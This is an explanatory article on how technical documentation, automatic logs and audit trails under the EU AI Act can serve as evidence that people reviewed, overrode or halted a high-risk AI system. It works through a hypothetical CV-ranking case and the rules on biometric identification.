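# Logs, technical documentation and audit trails as evidence of human oversight of AI systems

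## What has to be proved, and which records could prove it

Human oversight of an AI system means the arrangements by which people monitor the system and can disregard, override, reverse or stop what it does. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires these arrangements for high-risk AI systems, which are systems in a use or product category subject to the Act's strictest duties. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives as examples software that sorts CVs for recruiters and credit scoring that can lead to someone being refused a loan. The Act also requires that these systems be able to record events automatically and that their makers keep a written file on them. These records matter most when something has gone wrong and someone outside the organisation wants to know whether a person was in charge.

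In a hypothetical case, an employer uses software to rank job applications and rejects a woman whom the software placed near the bottom. She complains of discrimination. The employer answers that the software only recommends and that a recruiter made the decision. Several months later, an investigator has to test that answer. The recruiter doesn't remember her application, which was one of 400. Examining the software may not help either, since it is often impossible, as the Commission concedes, to find out why an AI system produced a particular decision or prediction. The investigator therefore has to rely on the records.

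The employer has a motive to answer that a human takes part in the decision. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025), a paper on fairness standards for machine learning, reports that people are more likely to trust an AI system when they hear this. But a human who formally takes the final decision will not necessarily keep the system out of the high-risk category, according to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), because the Commission's draft guidance on classification looks at the system's actual influence on employment decisions.

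### Review, override and halt

"In charge" is too vague to test. It can refer to any of these acts:

- **Review:** a person examined an output of the system.
- **Override:** a person replaced an output or reversed it.
- **Halt:** a person stopped the system.

Review is the hardest to prove, because most of it happens in the reviewer's head. A computer can record that the recruiter opened an application and clicked "confirm", but not whether she thought about it.

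Article 14(4)(d) of the AI Act covers a decision not to use the system, and otherwise a decision to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which proposes software to find gaps in an organisation's compliance with the Act, treats disregarding, overriding and reversing as separate abilities. It flags a gap unless a system supports each one independently and within the operational response time. That is stricter than the statute, which joins the verbs with "or" and sets no response time. The distinction is still useful to an investigator, because the traces differ. A recruiter who disregards the software's ranking and reads every CV from scratch may leave no record in the system. If she overrides the ranking, the file should contain both the software's value and her own. A reversal comes later, for instance when she withdraws a rejection letter that has already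 gone out.

To prove human oversight from a halt, an investigator needs evidence linking the stop to a person. The end of outputs is not enough, because outputs also stop when a server crashes.

### Possible, took place, effective

When the employer says that a recruiter was in charge, it may be claiming that oversight was possible, that it took place, or that it was effective. Evidence for one of these claims can be worthless for another.

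Oversight was possible if someone with the knowledge, tools and authority to intervene could have done so in time, even if nobody did. The investigator would check whether the recruiter's screen let her change a ranking, what training and instructions she had, and how many applications she had to get through in an hour. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), which matches the Act's requirements to methods of verification, has separate checks for whether an operator can take control of the system at any time during operation, whether the organisation has defined and documented its oversight mechanisms, and whether tamper-evident logs (logs built so that a later change can be detected) record the system's actions and decisions. An organisation could pass the checks on documents and logs while its override button does nothing, so a test is often the best evidence.

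The claim that oversight took place is about particular events, such as whether a given recruiter reviewed a given application before the rejection went out. An entry that records an override is strong evidence of this if the entry is genuine. It is also some evidence that an override was possible, at least for that person on that occasion. A recorded confirmation doesn't show that an override was possible, because a recruiter can click "confirm" on a screen that gives her no way to refuse.

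Effectiveness is harder to prove. Oversight was effective if it caught and corrected outputs that needed correction, or would have done so had there been any. An intervention alone does not prove this, because the recruiter may have replaced a sound ranking with a worse one. The investigator needs a standard for what the right ranking would have been, and the ranking software's log will rarely contain one. She also cannot assume that people do this work well. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* points out that the whole approach assumes humans can oversee algorithmic decisions effectively, and that studies have found they do it poorly. The paper adds that the result depends on the type of system, how transparent it is, and the overseers' training.

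Suppose the records show that the recruiter confirmed all 400 rankings. The software may have been right every time, or she may have missed its errors or never looked. The confirmations alone fit any of these possibilities, so a perfect approval record is weak evidence for or against human oversight.

There is some disagreement about how much of this the law demands. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a taxonomy of human roles in running AI systems, compares Article 14 with Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Article 22 concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing" and is most naturally read as requiring a human to take part in the decision. A person who merely rubber-stamps the output takes part in form but provides no meaningful oversight. Article 14 requires effective oversight, and the paper concludes that this means a person supervises the process and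 can step in, without necessarily taking part in each decision. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of penalties under oversight law, similarly reads Article 14 as requiring a human who is able to override the system, rather than one who is merely present.

If that is right, the employer could comply with Article 14 even though nobody looked at this woman's application, and the lack of any record of a review would not prove a breach. This reading suits a system that runs by itself under supervision. It fits the recruiter's case less well, because Article 14(4)(b) specifically mentions systems that give recommendations for people to decide on, and with those a person takes part in every decision. In any case, the employer in the example said that a recruiter made the decision, which is a stronger claim than saying that someone could have intervened, and the investigator can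 hold the employer to it.

### Provider, deployer and the duties in Articles 14 and 26

The AI Act divides the duties between the provider and the deployer, and most of the evidence is divided the same way. The provider is the organisation that builds an AI system or has one built, and then markets it or brings it into use under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. In the example, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

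A deployer can also be a provider. Most companies are deployers of most of the systems they run, according to a guide for executives in the National Law Review, but they become providers when they build a system themselves, even if it is only for internal use. They also become providers when they put their own brand on a high-risk system, substantially modify one, or start using another system for a high-risk purpose. An employer that has done any of these things can't rely on the vendor to supply everything an investigator needs.

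Article 14 is mainly a duty about design. In the current text, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, paragraph 1 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use, with the help of suitable interface tools. Paragraph 2 gives the aim: to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including those that arise from misuse a provider could reasonably foresee. Under paragraph 3 the measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and its context of use. The provider may build measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Paragraph 4 then lists what the overseers must be in a position to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

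- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor its operation so as to detect and address anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than it deserves;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in the system's operation, or bring it to a halt in a safe state through a "stop" button or something similar.

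Because paragraph 4 uses the word "enabled", the provider has to supply a system that makes these things possible, but the paragraph doesn't require anyone to review any given output. The item on automation bias shows the limits of this approach, since staff can know about over-reliance and still over-rely. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* treats a finding from clinical decision support as a failure of this provision, one that the drafters anticipated but the text could not prevent.

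Article 14 contains one rule that requires human review to take place. Under paragraph 5, the deployer of a remote biometric identification system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. There is an exception where EU or national law considers this disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum. Where the rule applies, the deployer would have to prove that the reviews took place, not just that they were possible.

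The deployer's main oversight duty, in Article 26(2), is to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Authority is the easiest of these for an investigator to overlook, because software does not display it. Even with a button to override the ranking, the recruiter lacks authority if she needs a manager's permission to use it and everyone knows the manager never gives it. Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff and resources, and Article 26(2) does not expressly require it to record whom it assigned, what training they had or what they were allowed to do. An employer without such a record will have trouble showing later that it complied.

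Some deployers must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. They are public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and users of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems. Under Article 27(1)(e), the assessment must describe how they implement human oversight. Ordinary private employers are not covered by this requirement.

### Documentation, logs and audit trails

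These terms often appear side by side, and they refer to quite different things.

| Record | Who makes it | When | What it can support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical documentation: the file on how a system was designed, tested and meant to be overseen | The provider | Before the system goes on the market or into service, with later updates | That oversight was possible, as far as the design goes |
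| Log: a record of events in separate entries | The system, automatically | While the system runs | That an act took place, if the system captures acts of that kind |
| Audit trail: linked records of who or what did each thing, in what order and under whose authority | Usually the deployer, from logs, case files and staff records | During use, or afterwards with more difficulty | That a particular person, with authority, acted at a particular point; some indirect evidence of effectiveness |

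Technical documentation can establish that the provider planned and tested an override function. Because it predates the recruiter's use of the system, it contains nothing about her or the day she dealt with the application.

A log is made at the time of the events, and no one has to remember to write it. But an investigator who reads "user 4471, status changed, 14:32" can't tell whether the status was the ranking, whether user 4471 was the recruiter or an automated script, or whether the letter had already gone out. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026), a paper on when records are adequate as evidence of oversight, argues that a bare log may satisfy part of the Act's recording duty and still fail to support a finding about oversight. According to the paper, a record can serve as evidence for such a finding only if someone can interpret it and relate it to the decision in dispute.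 It adds that having a well-structured record does not discharge the duties of oversight and monitoring.

An audit trail supplies the connections that the entry lacks. The AI Act does not define "audit trail", but in practice somebody has to link the entry to the application, the software version, the recruiter's name and the note that gave her authority over rankings. *ComplianceAtlas* counts a missing operator identifier and a missing link to the system's version as gaps in logging, separate from gaps in oversight itself. That separation is sensible because a firm's reviewers may be attentive even if its records are very poor, or may approve everything even if its records are immaculate.

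None of the three kinds of record can show by itself whether oversight was effective. An audit trail might show that the recruiter spent four seconds on each application, which suggests a cursory review. To find out whether she missed anything, someone would have to reassess the applications or test her on cases where the right answer is known.

### When the duties begin to apply

The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. Articles 14 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. An online guide to the amendment, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, puts the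 delay at 16 months for Annex III and 12 months for Annex I. The regulation's recitals attribute the delay to the lateness of technical standards, guidance and the national authorities meant to supervise compliance.

The dates were still in place on 20 November 2026, when Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reviewed the changes. It stresses that the legislature set fixed dates rather than tying them to the publication of standards. No authority has therefore been able to enforce Article 14 or Article 26(2), and what will count as sufficient proof under them has to be worked out from the text. The amended Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on both articles, which may settle some of the questions.

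Even after those dates, the Act will not cover many older systems. Under Article 111(2), it applies to a high-risk system that was already on the market or in service only if the system's design changes significantly from the relevant date onwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The recitals apply the test to the type and model, so if one unit was lawfully sold before the deadline, later units of the same design are also exempt. A private employer could therefore buy ranking software in 2029, in a version unchanged since 2026, and have none of the oversight or logging duties described here. The investigator would then depend on other laws and on whatever records the employer had chosen to keep.

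## Technical documentation: the written account of how oversight should work

Where the high-risk duties apply, the investigator can begin with the technical documentation, which the software company wrote before the woman applied. Under Article 11 of the AI Act, this file must show that the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14 on human oversight. The file must also give national authorities and notified bodies (outside organisations that assess some products before sale) enough information to check this. Annex IV sets its minimum contents.

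For most Annex III uses, nobody outside the company has to check the file before the system goes on sale. Under Annex VI, the provider examines its own documentation and verifies that its development process matches that documentation. Under Annex VII, a notified body reads the file, can demand more evidence, and runs its own tests if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems currently involve notified bodies, according to recital 43 of the European Union's Digital Omnibus. The ranking software therefore goes through self-assessment, and the investigator should read its file as the vendor's own account.

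### What Annex IV requires on oversight

Item 2(e) addresses oversight most directly. It requires the provider to assess which oversight measures Article 14 makes necessary, including technical measures that help deployers interpret the output. For ranking software, a useful assessment would list the mistakes a recruiter could make, such as trusting a low score on a CV that the software had misread, and explain which measure addresses each. But the item only requires the provider to assess which measures are needed, so a provider could write that recruiters need an override button without watching a recruiter use one.

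Item 3 requires detailed information about the monitoring, functioning and control of the system. It covers oversight measures again, as well as the system's limitations, its accuracy for the specific groups on whom deployers will use it, and foreseeable sources of discrimination. In a discrimination case, the investigator can learn from this what the reviewer should have looked for. If the vendor knew that its software underrated people with career breaks, and the woman had one, a recruiter who ignored the break did not carry out the check that the design depended on.

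Item 2(g) requires the provider to describe its testing and include the test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. The metrics must cover accuracy, robustness and compliance with the other requirements in the same section of the Act. Article 14 is in that section, so on a literal reading the provider has to explain how it measured whether people can oversee the system. But the Annex doesn't prescribe a method, so a signed report with the line "override function: passed" may mean only that a tester once clicked the button. A trial in which recruiters had to find planted errors would be far better evidence. The date also matters, because a report on last year's version is weak evidence about a screen the provider has since redesigned.

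Annex IV requires the provider to identify the system's version and its relation to earlier ones (item 1(a)), describe in detail any changes it planned in advance (2(f)), and describe the relevant changes it made over the system's life (6). From this information, the investigator should be able to work out which version was running when the recruiter handled the application. But neither Article 11 nor Annex IV expressly requires the provider to keep each earlier edition of the file. The investigator should ask for the file as it stood on the day of the decision, as well as the current one.

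Annex IV requires little detail about what the overseer sees. Where an AI system is part of a physical product, item 1(f) requires photographs or illustrations of the product's exterior and internal layout. For the user interface, item 1(g) requires only "a basic description". A vendor could comply without including a screenshot, and the investigator would then not know whether the recruiter was shown the full CV or had to click through several screens to reach it.

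Item 9 requires the provider to describe its post-market monitoring system, which is how it collects and reviews experience from systems in use to spot the need for corrections. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation. A vendor could plan, for example, to collect from each customer the share of rankings that recruiters change, and to look into any customer where that share is zero.

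The Commission was originally required to set a harmonised template for this plan in a binding implementing act. Under Article 72(3), as amended by the Omnibus, it must instead adopt guidance with a template by 2 September 2027. The template is voluntary under Recital 41, partly to give providers flexibility, so plans may well differ in how fully they cover oversight. The items in Annex IV itself appear to be unchanged, judging by Osborne Clarke's comparison of the old and new texts.

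The requirements may still be reduced for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. A new Article 2(13) allows limits on several articles, including those on documentation, instructions and oversight, where product law already protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and requirements this affects.

### What the deployer receives

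The Act entitles the employer to the instructions for use, which form part of the file and must accompany the system, but gives it no general right to the whole file. The minimum contents of the instructions, set by Article 13(3), include the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, known circumstances that may create risks, information for interpreting the output where applicable, and, under point (d), the oversight measures. The instructions are the obvious place for the provider to pass on any measures it leaves to the deployer, such as having a second recruiter look at borderline cases.

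Whether an oversight requirement binds the deployer can depend on where it is written. Article 26(1) requires deployers to take measures to ensure that they use a high-risk system in accordance with its instructions. If the instructions call for a trained reviewer, the investigator can hold the employer, as deployer, to that. If the requirement appears only elsewhere in the technical documentation, the employer can fairly reply that it never saw it, and the vendor has to explain why it withheld an oversight measure from the people meant to carry it out.

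Point (f) requires the provider to describe, "where relevant", the mechanisms in the system that allow deployers to collect, store and interpret the logs properly. To collect and store them, the employer needs to know whether logging is on by default, how to export the entries and when the software overwrites old ones. A good description would help the investigator most with interpretation, since it could explain what "status changed" refers to and whether "user 4471" could be an automated script. The description only has to cover mechanisms inside the system, so it need not mention the employer's email server or personnel files, where much of the other evidence will be.

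Providers that register a high-risk system in the EU's database must also submit its instructions for use in electronic form, unless it is used in law enforcement, migration, asylum or border control. This gives the investigator a copy that did not come from the employer.

An employer that becomes the provider, for instance by substantially modifying the software, needs more than the instructions. The amended Article 25(2) requires the original provider to supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

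### Record-keeping and responsibility inside the provider

Article 17 requires the provider to run a quality management system and document it in written policies, procedures and instructions. Under point (k), these must include systems and procedures for keeping all relevant documentation and information. Point (m) requires an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff for everything else the article lists, including testing, modifications, post-market monitoring and reporting serious incidents.

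The framework may assign a task to a post, such as "head of product safety", without naming anyone. To find the person who approved the override function, the investigator would have to combine the framework with the signature on the test report. Neither will identify the recruiter or her manager, because Article 17 covers only the provider's organisation. To identify them, the investigator depends on the employer's records of whom it assigned.

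The paperwork will also vary between providers, because Article 17(2) makes it proportionate to the provider's size while still requiring the rigour needed for compliance. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring system can satisfy most of Article 17, including points (k) and (m), by following the governance rules in financial services law. An investigator would then look for the equivalent records in the bank's general compliance files.

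### The simplified form for smaller firms

Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), including start-ups, may provide the Annex IV information in simplified form. In July 2026 the Omnibus extended this option to small mid-caps, firms that have outgrown the SME definition but, according to recital 6, face similar administrative burdens. The law firm Cuatrecasas notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) that the extension was in the Commission's first proposal and remained substantially unchanged through the negotiations.

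A firm that chooses the simplified route must use a form that the Commission has to establish and notified bodies have to accept. As of October 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published the form, and Article 11 sets no deadline for it. Until the form is available, a small vendor preparing its file has to follow Annex IV in full or wait.

The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only whether a system is high-risk, and guidance on compliance obligations is to follow, according to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026). A Commission notice, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, lists planned guidelines on the parts of the quality management system that smaller firms may simplify.

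Every element of Annex IV remains mandatory for these firms, so the form can shorten the account of oversight but should not remove it. How much the form shortens it will matter to investigators. If the form has a two-line box for oversight measures, many vendors will write only something like "a trained reviewer checks every rejection".

### What the draft logging standard would add

Annex IV has no separate item on the design of the logs, although the file as a whole must demonstrate compliance with Article 12, the Act's logging requirement. A draft international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC DIS 24970, would fill much of this gap. It appears as ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Clause 5.8 lists fourteen things that the technical documentation must contain where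 they apply. (The rest of the draft is mostly about what to record and how to store it.)

The first two items are the criteria for deciding which events are relevant and the criteria for logging them, and the provider has to explain and justify both. An investigator needs these criteria to interpret a missing entry. If the provider chose to log only changed rankings, the log would have no entry for a recruiter who read the CV carefully and agreed with the software.

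Item (c) requires the provider to specify any interaction with human controllers. The draft defines a controller as an authorised human "or another external agent" that monitors a system's output and corrects it, so the word alone does not establish that a person was involved. Control points are the parts of the interface through which a controller can act, such as a function or a physical switch. If the vendor listed every control point on the recruiter's screen, the investigator could test whether using each one creates a log entry.

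The provider must explain and justify the accuracy and precision of timestamps. If the software records times only to the nearest minute, two consecutive confirmations at 14:32 might be four seconds apart or fifty, and an investigator could not tell a glance from a short but real check.

Item (l) covers failures, and the draft's example is full log memory. The system might stop working, overwrite its oldest entries, or carry on without recording anything new, and each choice leaves a different pattern. If the system is designed to overwrite, the investigator would expect the oldest reviews to be missing after a busy week. If it is designed to stop, a week of rankings with no log entries needs another explanation, such as deletion.

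None of this is binding. The draft was sent out for a vote due to close on 10 February 2026, with a warning that its contents could change, and the catalogue entry listed June 2027 as the publication date. A published standard gives providers a legal presumption of conformity only once it is cited in the EU's Official Journal. Until then, clause 5.8 is most useful as a list of questions an investigator can ask the vendor.

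### Turning a promise into statements that logs can test

"A trained reviewer checks every rejection" sounds reassuring, but it would be hard to prove false. It does not specify what training counts, what checking involves, or whether the check comes before or after the applicant hears the result. The vendor could break it into statements like these, in which the figure of 90 seconds is invented for the example:

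| Question | Statement in the file | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who? | Only people on the employer's list of reviewers, who have completed the course for this version, can confirm a rejection | User identifiers in the log that match the list and the training records | A confirmation from a script, a shared account or someone who took the course later |
| Every rejection, and when? | The system sends no rejection letter until a reviewer has confirmed it | An earlier review entry for each letter | One letter with no earlier review entry |
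| How long? | The reviewer has the application open for at least 90 seconds or records a reason for a shorter check | Opening and confirmation times | Shorter checks with no reason |
| With what information? | The reviewer opens the full CV and sees the factors that lowered the ranking | Entries for the opened CV, and the screen design for that version | Confirmations with the CV unopened |
| With what power? | The reviewer can change the ranking or keep the applicant in without anyone's approval | Permission settings on the day, and earlier overrides that took effect | Overrides that the system blocked or sent to a manager |

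Several of these correspond to Article 14(4). The training helps a reviewer understand the system, the display of factors helps her interpret the output, and the measure in the last row lets her disregard or override it.

Checking that every rejection was reviewed requires a count of rejections from outside the ranking software, because the log alone would not show that any reviews were missing. If the employer's mail server sent 400 rejection letters and the log contains 397 reviews, three rejections need explaining.

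An investigator can use the minimum review time to identify reviews that were too fast. At 90 seconds each, 400 reviews take ten hours, so a recruiter who finished them in one morning cannot have followed the procedure. But a fixed minimum is a crude measure. A recruiter can see in five seconds that an applicant for a driving job has no licence, and one who wants to look diligent can leave the window open without reading the application. The vendor should therefore explain how it arrived at the figure, ideally through trials with real reviewers, and allow for exceptions.

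Logs are weakest as evidence that people have the power to override the system, because if nobody has ever overridden a ranking, the entries cannot show whether an override would have worked. The vendor can design the override permission, but the employer decides who holds it, so the instructions for use need to cover both that permission and training.

Vendors have a reason to avoid such precision, since an investigator could later prove any statement in the table false. But Article 11 requires information "in a clear and comprehensive form". It seems hard to argue that the original sentence meets that standard, though no authority has yet had to decide.

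### Why the file cannot show what the recruiter did

If the vendor wrote all five statements and built the software to match, it would have shown only that the product could hold back rejection letters until someone had reviewed them. The file does not have to cover whether the employer used it that way. Under Article 11, the file must show that the system meets the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk AI, while the deployer's duties are in Section 3. Item 6 of Annex IV covers only changes that the provider made, so the file would still be accurate if the employer had switched off the hold on letters.

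The investigator also needs to check the vendor's description of its own design. Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose by the vendor's sales materials and statements as well as its instructions and technical documentation. If the vendor promises rejections "with no human effort" in its brochure, the investigator has good reason to doubt technical documentation that describes a person reviewing each one.

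Still, the investigator would struggle to interpret the log without the file. Suppose the letter to the woman went out at 14:30 and the log shows a review of her application at 14:32. According to the file, the system holds every letter until the review is complete, and its clocks are accurate to within a second, so this sequence should have been impossible. Either the hold failed, which is a question for the vendor, or someone at the employer turned it off, and the investigator would next ask for the history of that setting. Without the file, the two times would look harmless, and the employer could say that its recruiters always catch up on their reviews later in the day.

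## Which events the AI Act requires a system to record

The investigator can get the review entry from 14:32, or the history of the hold on letters, only if the software recorded them. Article 12 of the AI Act governs what a high-risk system must be able to record. Its only mention of people who check an output concerns biometric identification. The Digital Omnibus postponed the article but appears to have left its wording unchanged, since the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, which carries the new dates, matches the text in the European Commission's *Article 12*.

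### "Technically allow", "automatic" and "lifetime"

Article 12(1) requires high-risk systems to "technically allow" the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. Read literally, this requires only a capability, so a vendor complies by building a working logging function, even if it is off when the customer installs the software. Article 12 does not oblige the employer to turn it on either. Article 26(6) requires the employer to keep the logs that the system generates and that are under its control, but a system with logging turned off generates none. The instructions for use can require logging to be on, and Article 26(1) requires the employer to follow them. An investigator who finds an empty log should therefore check the instructions for a line such as "keep event logging on" before deciding who broke which rule.

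"Automatic" means that the system has to make the entry. CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), a draft from the European Committee for Standardization meant to support Article 12, defines the word as functioning without human intervention under specified conditions. If the recruiter writes "ranking looks wrong, called her anyway" in a notebook, the note is useful evidence but not a log. If she clicks "override" and the software records it, the recording is automatic even though the act was hers. Article 12 can therefore cover human acts, but only those done through the software.

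"Lifetime" refers to how long the logging capability must last, so the vendor can't remove logging in an update four years after the sale. Other articles set the retention periods for the entries, which don't all have to be kept for as long as the system exists. Article 12 also doesn't require logs to be tamper-evident.

The Act doesn't define "event". CEN's draft defines it broadly, as a change of state of any type or a change in a set of circumstances, and a note adds that an event can also be an expected change that doesn't occur. By that definition, a missing review is an event. If a confirmation was required before a letter went out and none came, the software could log its absence, which would help an investigator far more than an unexplained gap. However, the draft's examples are all technical, such as changes in sensor values, prediction accuracy, processor use, security status or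 data quality.

### The purposes in paragraph 2

Article 12 has no general list of events. Paragraph 2 instead requires a level of traceability appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and logging capabilities that enable the recording of events relevant for:

- spotting situations that could make the system a "risk", as Article 79(1) uses the term, or that could lead to a substantial modification;
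- facilitating the provider's post-market monitoring under Article 72;
- monitoring the system's operation, which is the deployer's duty under Article 26(5).

A "risk" here is a potential harm that goes beyond what is reasonable and acceptable, given the product's intended purpose or its normal and foreseeable use. CEN's draft reproduces this definition from EU product law. For AI systems, the harm must be to health, safety or fundamental rights. A tendency to underrate applicants with career breaks might qualify, though one badly ranked CV probably would not. To spot that tendency, someone would need the inputs and rankings of many applicants.

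A substantial modification is a change after sale that the provider did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Suppose the employer turned off the hold on letters. If the vendor had assessed the software only with the hold on, turning it off could affect compliance with Article 14, and the software should be able to log the change. If the vendor had assessed the hold as an optional feature, turning it off would not be a substantial modification, and the investigator would need another reason why the software should have recorded it.

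Article 26(5), as the European Commission's *Article 26* reproduces it, requires the deployer to monitor the system according to the instructions for use. If the deployer has reason to think that following the instructions may create a risk, it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Financial institutions subject to EU governance rules fulfil the monitoring duty by following those rules.

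Article 26(5) requires the suspension but doesn't require a log entry for it. The best evidence may be outside the system, in the notice that the employer sent to the vendor and the authority. Each will have a dated copy that the employer cannot alter. A police force has to disclose less, because the duty to notify does not cover its sensitive operational data.

### The prescribed minimum for remote biometric identification

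Paragraph 3 sets minimum logging requirements for remote biometric identification systems. These systems identify people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other biometric data with a reference database. The category excludes software that only confirms that someone is who they claim to be, such as the face check that unlocks a phone.

| What the log must be able to record | What an investigator can learn | What remains open |
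| --- | --- | --- |
| Start and end date and time of each use | Whether the system was running at the time in question | When anyone reviewed a particular match |
| The reference database that the system checked | Which watchlist produced the match | Whether the watchlist was accurate |
| The input data that led to a match | Which image the reviewers should have examined | What their screens showed, and what happened in searches without a match |
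| The identity of the people who verified the result | Whom to question | What each of them decided, when, and on what grounds |

The last row refers to the two separate verifications that Article 14(5) requires before the deployer acts on a match. Two names in a log are evidence that two people took part, but poor evidence that they worked separately, since the second may have copied the first.

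Paragraph 3 requires the log to record the times of use, but not the time of each verification. CEN's draft defines operational use as a continuous period in which the system is active and performing identification. A camera system at a railway station might therefore have a single "use" from 06:00 to 22:00, with hundreds of matches in it. If the police stopped a man at 15:10, a minimal log would show the hours of operation, the database, his image and the names of the two officers who verified the match. It would not show whether they verified it before or after the stop, which determines whether the police complied with Article 14(5).

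Recital 73, which explains the two-person check, comes closer to requiring a record of the act itself. It says the two people may come from one or more organisations and may include the system's operator. It adds that the check should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and that it could be sufficient for the system to record the separate verifications automatically in its logs. This seems to mean that the deployer needs no extra paperwork, such as signed forms, but it can't sensibly mean that a log entry replaces the check. To record "separate verifications", a system has to store at least an entry for each person with that person's decision. A recital is not binding by itself, but this one is a good argument against a vendor that built only a field for two names.

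The two-person check has an exception for some policing, migration, border control and asylum work. Article 12(3) does not repeat that exception, so the software must still be able to record who verified a result. But an exempt agency may have no names to enter, so an investigator has to find out whether the exception applied before treating a blank field as proof of a breach.

Article 26(10) also requires the police file to document each use of a biometric identification system that searches recorded material after the event. Market surveillance and data protection authorities can request that documentation, apart from sensitive operational data. The same paragraph forbids the police from taking a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based solely on the system's output, but it does not expressly require the file to state what else the officer relied on.

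Under Article 26(10), a deployer that uses a system in a targeted search for a suspect or convicted person usually needs authorisation from a judicial authority, or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to judicial review. It must request authorisation beforehand, or without undue delay and within 48 hours. If the request is rejected, the deployer must immediately stop using the system for that search and delete the personal data linked to that use. The deletion protects the person, but it may also remove some of the evidence of what officers did before the refusal.

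### Reviews, overrides and halts in every other system

Article 12 does not expressly require the ranking software, or any other high-risk system outside remote biometric identification, to log a review, an override or a halt. A vendor could conclude that its software has to record rankings, errors and version changes, and that what recruiters do with the rankings is the employer's concern.

The argument for an implied duty is that overrides can show where a system is going wrong. A recruiter who moves an applicant from place 380 to place 12 has marked a ranking she believes is wrong. Several dozen such changes, all for applicants with career breaks, may be the earliest sign of discrimination. A halt can be an even clearer sign of a problem, since people don't often stop a system that is working well. A log without these entries would probably do little to identify risks. It would also make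 monitoring harder for the employer, which can't judge how a recommendation system is operating if it sees the recommendations but not what people did with them.

The best argument that the Act requires a system to record reviews and overrides probably comes from post-market monitoring. Under Article 72(2), the provider must collect data that allow it to evaluate whether the system continues to comply with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14 on human oversight. Without data on reviews or overrides, a provider will struggle to evaluate whether people can still oversee its system.

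The counterargument is that the legislature required the identity of reviewers in the biometric rule, so it seems to have deliberately omitted that requirement for other systems. Paragraph 2 also concerns the traceability of the system's functioning, and a recruiter is not part of the system. A note on Article 12 in CEN's draft similarly describes traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning, in enough detail for an authority or the provider to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Article 72(2) lets the provider use data from deployers or other sources, so a provider could survey its customers about overrides instead of logging them.

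Paragraph 3 also requires the times of use, so the inference from silence would mean that ranking software need not record when it ranked anyone, which would be an odd conclusion. The distinction between the system and the person is a better argument, but intended purpose makes it less clear, because that purpose includes the conditions of use in the vendor's instructions. If the instructions specify that a recruiter decides on every rejection, software that sends rejections unaided is operating outside its intended purpose. An authority could detect this from the log only if the log included the recruiter's decisions.

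Paragraph 2 probably covers overrides and halts that pass through the software, at least where they point to a fault. The case for logging confirmations is weaker, since each additional confirmation gives the vendor little information about risk. Still, the vendor needs at least a count of the rankings that reviewers left unchanged, because thirty overrides among 40 rankings mean something different from thirty among 4,000.

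Paragraph 2 gives the least support to recording who acted. An entry such as "ranking changed from 380 to 12" serves all of the paragraph's purposes reasonably well without a name. So even on a generous reading, the investigator might learn that somebody overrode the ranking but not who did.

### What ISO/IEC 24970 adds

The draft international standard on AI logging, whose demands on documentation appeared earlier, is more explicit about human acts. In the version that the European standards bodies circulated as CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), the events that trigger logging fall into three groups:

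- **Operation:** for example software errors, unusual inputs, and a user's request and its outcome.
- **Automated monitoring:** for example signs of an attack, unwanted bias, or model drift, which is a gradual change in the model's behaviour or accuracy.
- **Human oversight:** manual interventions and audits.

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrotechnical association, similarly describes the human oversight triggers as interventions by users or operators. An override or a halt fits that description, but a review that ends in agreement fits it less well, because a recruiter who reads a CV and accepts the system's ranking has not intervened.

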